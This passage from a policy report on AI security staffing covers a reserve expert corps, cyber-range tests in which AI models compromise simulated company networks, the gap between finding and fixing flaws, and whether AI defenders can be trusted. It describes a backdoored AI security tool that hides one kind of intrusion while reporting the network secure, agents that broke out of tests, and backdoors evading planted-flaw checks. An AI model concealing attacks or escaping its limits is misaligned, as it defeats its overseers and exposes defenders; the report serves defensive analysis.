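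Conflict-of-interest rules are a further obstacle for staff at AI companies, who often own shares or options in their employer. The rules may require them to sell these before advising the government, which few would do for a few weeks' work. One of the more flexible hiring schemes excludes staff of for-profit companies.

LawAI proposes a national reserve corps. Before any emergency, the government would recruit experts, start their security clearances, and train them alongside officials, perhaps twice a year. The experts would keep their normal jobs, but in a crisis they could serve for up to 130 days a year under somewhat looser conflict-of-interest rules. The government would pay them, and their employers might top up that pay.

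If 100 reservists each served 130 days, they would supply 13,000 working days, or about 57 full-time posts at 230 days a year. That is close to the 40 to 60 full-time equivalents Chaver estimates for the problems she identifies as neglected. But the corps would not create any new specialists. In a crisis that affected several AI companies, those companies would need the same people, and LawAI expects some to resist lending them. Some reservists might also have to investigate a failure at their own company.

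The plan suits sudden problems, such as finding copies of an escaped AI system or working out whether a stolen model can help make a biological weapon. LawAI deliberately leaves prevention to permanent staff. A reserve can't make up for a lack of hardware specialists on a chip project that needed them three years earlier.

### How quickly AI systems are learning to attack

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures AI systems' hacking ability partly by the length of the tasks they can complete. It estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then calculates the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, under a fixed limit on computation, that length was 16 minutes. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the best models' figure had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, which is almost sixfold growth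 per year. An estimate made three months earlier was a doubling every eight months, or 2.8-fold growth per year.

Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend, though it is unclear by how much because they solved nearly all the longest tasks. Only six tasks were estimated to take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest took 12. AISI also tested the models on two simulated company networks that had no defenders. A newer version of Mythos Preview took over one network in six of ten attempts and the other in three of ten.

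The institute then built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate sections for offices, administration and research. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the network's designers did not plant a route for the attacker to find. The AI systems started with access to the network but no password, and had to obtain the credentials of the research section's main administrator. Both Astra models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

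The attacks cost little. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. At $150 an hour, $168 would pay for little more than an hour of a human tester's work. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra needed just over five hours, presumably in one of its faster runs, to solve a test that had taken five months to prepare.

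Several conditions made the attack easier than a real one. OpenAI's safeguards were off, no security team responded, and AISI had disabled one of Windows' protections. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach internal machines without first breaking into the outer ones, according to Help Net Security. The network was small and had no real users. But a larger budget or a human partner might have improved the results, and AISI has so far tested only OpenAI's models on this network.

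Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) as saying the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. They also don't show that a model could evade a capable security team. Haigh adds that many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one. The test is therefore good evidence that AI can do much of a skilled tester's technical work, but weak evidence about how an attack on a well-staffed frontier developer would go.

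### Finding flaws is easier than fixing them

Defenders can use the same ability to search their own systems. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in May that the company and about 50 partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities. It concluded that finding flaws no longer limited progress, and that people now had to verify, report and repair them faster.

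Repairs lagged far behind discoveries. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 open-source projects and knew of 97 repairs, or 6%. Some of the volunteers who maintain such software asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. VulnCheck, which sells information on software flaws, calculated that Anthropic had reported less than 10% of its findings to the people who could fix them. Maintainers had repaired 18 of the published flaws before Anthropic reported them.

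The security expert Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, disputes Anthropic's account. He denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities, thinks something is odd about the data, and objects that the company asks people to trust it without publishing the details. His criticism is a good reason not to rely on the exact figures, but it weakens the broader point that AI finds flaws cheaply less, since AISI has tested several companies' models itself.

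If one engineer needs a day to confirm, repair and retest each flaw, 10,000 flaws take about 43 years of work. AI can write many of the repairs, but someone has to check that they don't break anything else. Making flaws easier to find can therefore raise demand for experienced engineers for a while, even as it reduces the need for people who search for flaws.

### Which work AI leaves to people

AI helps most where a computer holds all the information and a quick test shows whether the answer is right. The table applies this rule to the main specialisms, based on judgement rather than measurement, for the next few years.

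| Specialism | Work that AI is likely to make cheaper | Work likely to remain |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure security | Searching code and settings for flaws, reading logs, repeated test attacks | Separating physical networks, deciding how much disruption to accept |
| Hardware security | Reviewing designs and firmware, analysing measurements | Setting requirements with chipmakers, opening chips, waiting for factories |
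| Compliance verification | Comparing declarations with records, attacking prototype tools | Negotiating access, inspecting sites, convincing both states |
| Personnel security | Noticing unusual behaviour on the network | Interviewing staff, earning their confidence, deciding whom to trust |
| Supply-chain security | Scanning libraries and model files | Inspecting deliveries, choosing suppliers |

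For cryptography and formal verification, AI already writes some of the proofs, but people still have to decide what a system should guarantee.

Much of the work that remains is slow for reasons largely unrelated to expertise. An AI system might suggest a better chip design in an afternoon, but a factory would still need months to make the chip. Better inspection software would not persuade a state to admit inspectors it has refused. The specialisms where AI saves the most labour may therefore not be the ones where a shortage would do the most harm.

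AI may also reduce the future supply of experienced people. Only 16% of organisations in the SANS Institute survey had cut security staff because of AI. But among organisations whose roles were changing, 32% had reduced the number of analysts who watch for attacks, which is a common first job in security. If beginners cannot get these jobs, fewer people will have ten years' experience in 2036.

If the length of tasks that AI can complete kept doubling every 4.7 months, it would grow about 34-fold during a typical two-year master's degree. Skills that mainly involve finding known kinds of software flaw could lose much of their value before a student graduates. The trend may slow down, but it is a reason for beginners choosing a specialism now to prefer hardware, physical systems or work with people.

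### Do attackers gain as much?

Nevo expects attackers to benefit from new tools sooner than defenders, because attackers can use a tool as soon as it works. Defenders have to evaluate it, get approval, coordinate with others and install fixes on critical systems without interrupting them. An attacker also needs only one usable flaw, while a defender has to deal with many.

Defenders have advantages of their own. Developers can give an AI system their complete source code and network plans, which an outsider would first have to steal. They can test a product before release and repeat the test every night. Defenders may also get the best models first, and can use them in the months before open-weight models catch up, a lag that AISI has measured.

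The balance depends on how quickly defenders use this time. Suppose they get a model four months before attackers have one as good. If finding and repairing the worst flaws takes two months, they finish two months early, but if it takes six, attackers have two months to exploit what is left. Dealing with vulnerabilities within hours rather than days, as the NCSC advises, would help close that gap, but it requires people with the authority and knowledge to change important systems quickly.

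AI probably helps weaker groups more than it helps the strongest states. A state with 1,000 experts and a stock of undisclosed security flaws can work faster with AI, but a small criminal group may gain skills it never had. A defence built for SL3 might then face attacks that used to require an SL4 attacker, and developers would need stronger protection even if no new state became hostile.

### Can the AI defender be trusted?

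According to Nevo, the share of companies using AI to manage their security rose from 17% in May 2023 to 55% in August 2024. He warns that these systems will make software less secure unless users first confirm that nobody has compromised the systems. A security tool often needs wide access, so an attacker who controls it gains that access.

In one scenario in LawAI's report, electricity network operators use an AI system to detect attacks, and it works well in tests and early use. But a hostile state has planted a backdoor in it. During an international crisis, the system stops reporting one kind of intrusion and still indicates that the network is secure. The operators suspect the system but find no malware. They can switch it off and lose their main defence, or leave it on and perhaps help the attacker.

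The danger also exists without an outside attacker. The agents that broke out of their tests in 2026 had the skills a developer would want in an automated tester. To use such a system safely, the developer has to limit what it can reach, record what it does and be ready to stop it. More automation would therefore increase demand in one of the smallest areas, how to use untrusted AI, where Chaver counted only 5 to 15 people.

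How far a developer has to trust the AI depends on the task. An engineer can check a reported flaw by reproducing the attack, so even an untrustworthy model can be useful, but there is no such test when the model reports that it found nothing. A second model from another company might catch what the first one missed, though both could miss the same flaws because their training data was similar. The developer can also plant flaws and see whether the model finds them. But a model with a backdoor might report all of these and conceal only the kind its attacker intends to use, so someone has to guess which kind that might be and include it in the test.
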